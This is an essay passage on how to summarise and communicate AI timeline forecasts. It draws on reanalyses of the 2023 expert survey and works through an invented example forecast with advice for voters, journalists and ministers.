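Summaries can change a forecast more than framing does. For example, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had separate questions for AI researchers about automating every task and every occupation, with 1,714 responses about tasks and 774 about occupations. Most people who heard about the survey heard only one year, 2047, which was the median for tasks.

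In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the answers. He treated the two questions as different wordings of the same one and combined them with equal weight. For each year, he used the median researcher's probability instead of the average, which earlier analyses had used.

| Summary of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
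|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey therefore supports both "as likely as not by 2047" and "unlikely by 2048". The figures are old, so nobody should quote either row as a current expert forecast.

Adamczewski recommends never reducing researchers' forecasts to a single median year. In his short version, full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. Unlike "2047", this shows clearly that experts are unsure. A longer version also shows how much they disagree, with the middle half of researchers giving chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

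But the new summary also moves the 20% point 17 years later, which matters to anyone preparing for an early arrival. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the questions and very little in using the median over the average. If, for example, nine researchers gave AGI by 2035 a 1% chance and a tenth gave it 91%, the median would be 1% and the average 10%. Both figures are correct, but a government that saw only the median wouldn't learn that one researcher thought AGI by 2035 was very likely.

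People who read the summaries then write their own. Adamczewski found seven recent articles that cited a date from the survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations. Grilo (2025) soon presented his analysis under a new headline, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*.

The survey's results also depended on how the question was worded. Half of the researchers asked about tasks were given a probability and asked for the year, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away. The others were given a year and asked for the probability. Their median was only 30% for 20 years away and didn't reach 50% until 40 years away. Forecasters should therefore answer the question both ways and try to reconcile the answers before publishing either.

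### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Suppose a group of forecasters wants to replace the slogan "AGI by 2030" with something more useful. They might publish the following statement in December 2026. All the numbers are invented.

> By AGI we mean AI that anyone can buy and that does at least 90% of the desk work in nearly every profession as well as a good professional, at no greater cost. We think the chance that it will exist is 15% by the end of 2028 (two years from now), 35% by the end of 2030, 60% by the end of 2036 and 80% by the end of 2046. Members of our group gave between 10% and 60% for 2030. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, we think there is a 10% chance that within ten years of arriving it causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. If it arrives later, we think the chance is 5%, because there will be more time to prepare. We will revise this forecast at the end of 2027.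 Our figure for 2030 will rise to 50% if AI can by then complete most month-long software projects without help, which we think is as likely as not, and fall to 20% if it can't. Governments should require independent tests of new models whenever AGI arrives. If it comes by 2030, they will also need emergency plans that work under existing laws. If it comes after 2036, training more safety researchers now will have been worth the money.

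The definition comes first because the probabilities depend heavily on it, as the gap between tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey showed. The four probabilities show that the group thinks AGI by 2030 is less likely than not and gives a 20% chance that it comes after 2046 or never. A reader could easily have taken the slogan as a near-certainty, and that misunderstanding is what makes a missed date so damaging.

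Separating arrival from harm lets readers work out the number that probably matters most to them. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and then causes such a catastrophe is

0.35 × 0.10 = 3.5%.

The slogan is compatible with 3.5%, 35% and no danger at all. The harm needs a definition too. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. But when AI Impacts asked other researchers for the chance that humans' *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should have been no higher than the first.

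Saying what would change the forecast lets readers check it before 2030, and also lets them check whether the group is consistent. The possible revised figures, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the current one:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%.

If the group had said that success would raise the figure to 50% and failure would leave it at 35%, the group should already have been giving the average, 42.5%.

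The last paragraph names actions because frightened people who see nothing useful to do may stop listening. It starts with a measure that makes sense on any timeline, so readers who reject the probabilities can still agree with it.

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Define the event and the harm | Direct AI evidence, from researchers' answers to differently worded questions |
| Ask for both a year and a probability when making the forecast | Direct AI evidence, from the same survey |
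| Give probabilities for several years | Another field (probabilities improved decisions about icy roads), and reasoning |
| Put a number beside any word such as "likely" | Another field (climate reports) |
| Show the range of opinion in numbers | Another field (official statistics and COVID-19) |
| Give the date with the delay | Mostly reasoning, with some evidence from choices about money |
| Separate arrival from harm | Reasoning alone |
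| Say what would change the forecast | Reasoning alone |
| Name useful actions | Another field (health messages) |

The direct evidence on AI comes from experts answering questions, not from the public reading forecasts. An experiment could compare the slogan with the longer statement by asking readers of each how likely they think AGI is by 2030, how likely they think catastrophe is, and how worried they feel.

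### What a voter, a journalist and a minister need

Few voters will read four paragraphs, so a shorter version could say that there is a 35% chance of AI doing nearly all desk work as well as professionals by the end of 2030, and a 3.5% chance that this happens and leads to a catastrophe. It should then name the measure voters are being asked to support. It can leave out the forecasters' disagreements and the revision rule, as long as the full statement is easy to find.

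A journalist needs a sentence that stays true when quoted alone. Van der Bles complains in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that "estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes". Forecasters make this more likely when they answer "So when will it happen?" with a year. The median in the invented forecast falls around 2034, so a reporter who remembers the old slogan could announce a four-year delay. The same kind of mistake followed *AI 2027*. The group should supply its earlier probability for the same event and the same year, so that reporters can compare the forecasts fairly. The BBC experiment suggests that journalists can print a range without losing readers' trust.

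A minister needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before a decision takes effect. Under the invented forecast, a law that takes four years to pass and enforce has a 35% chance of coming too late, compared with 15% for a measure that takes two years under existing powers. A minister who heard only the median, 2034, might schedule the law for the end of 2030 and think there were more than three years to spare. The minister also needs to know about the disagreement within the group, because a minister who trusts the member who gave 60% should choose the faster measure even if it is considerably weaker. This advice for the three audiences is based only on reasoning.
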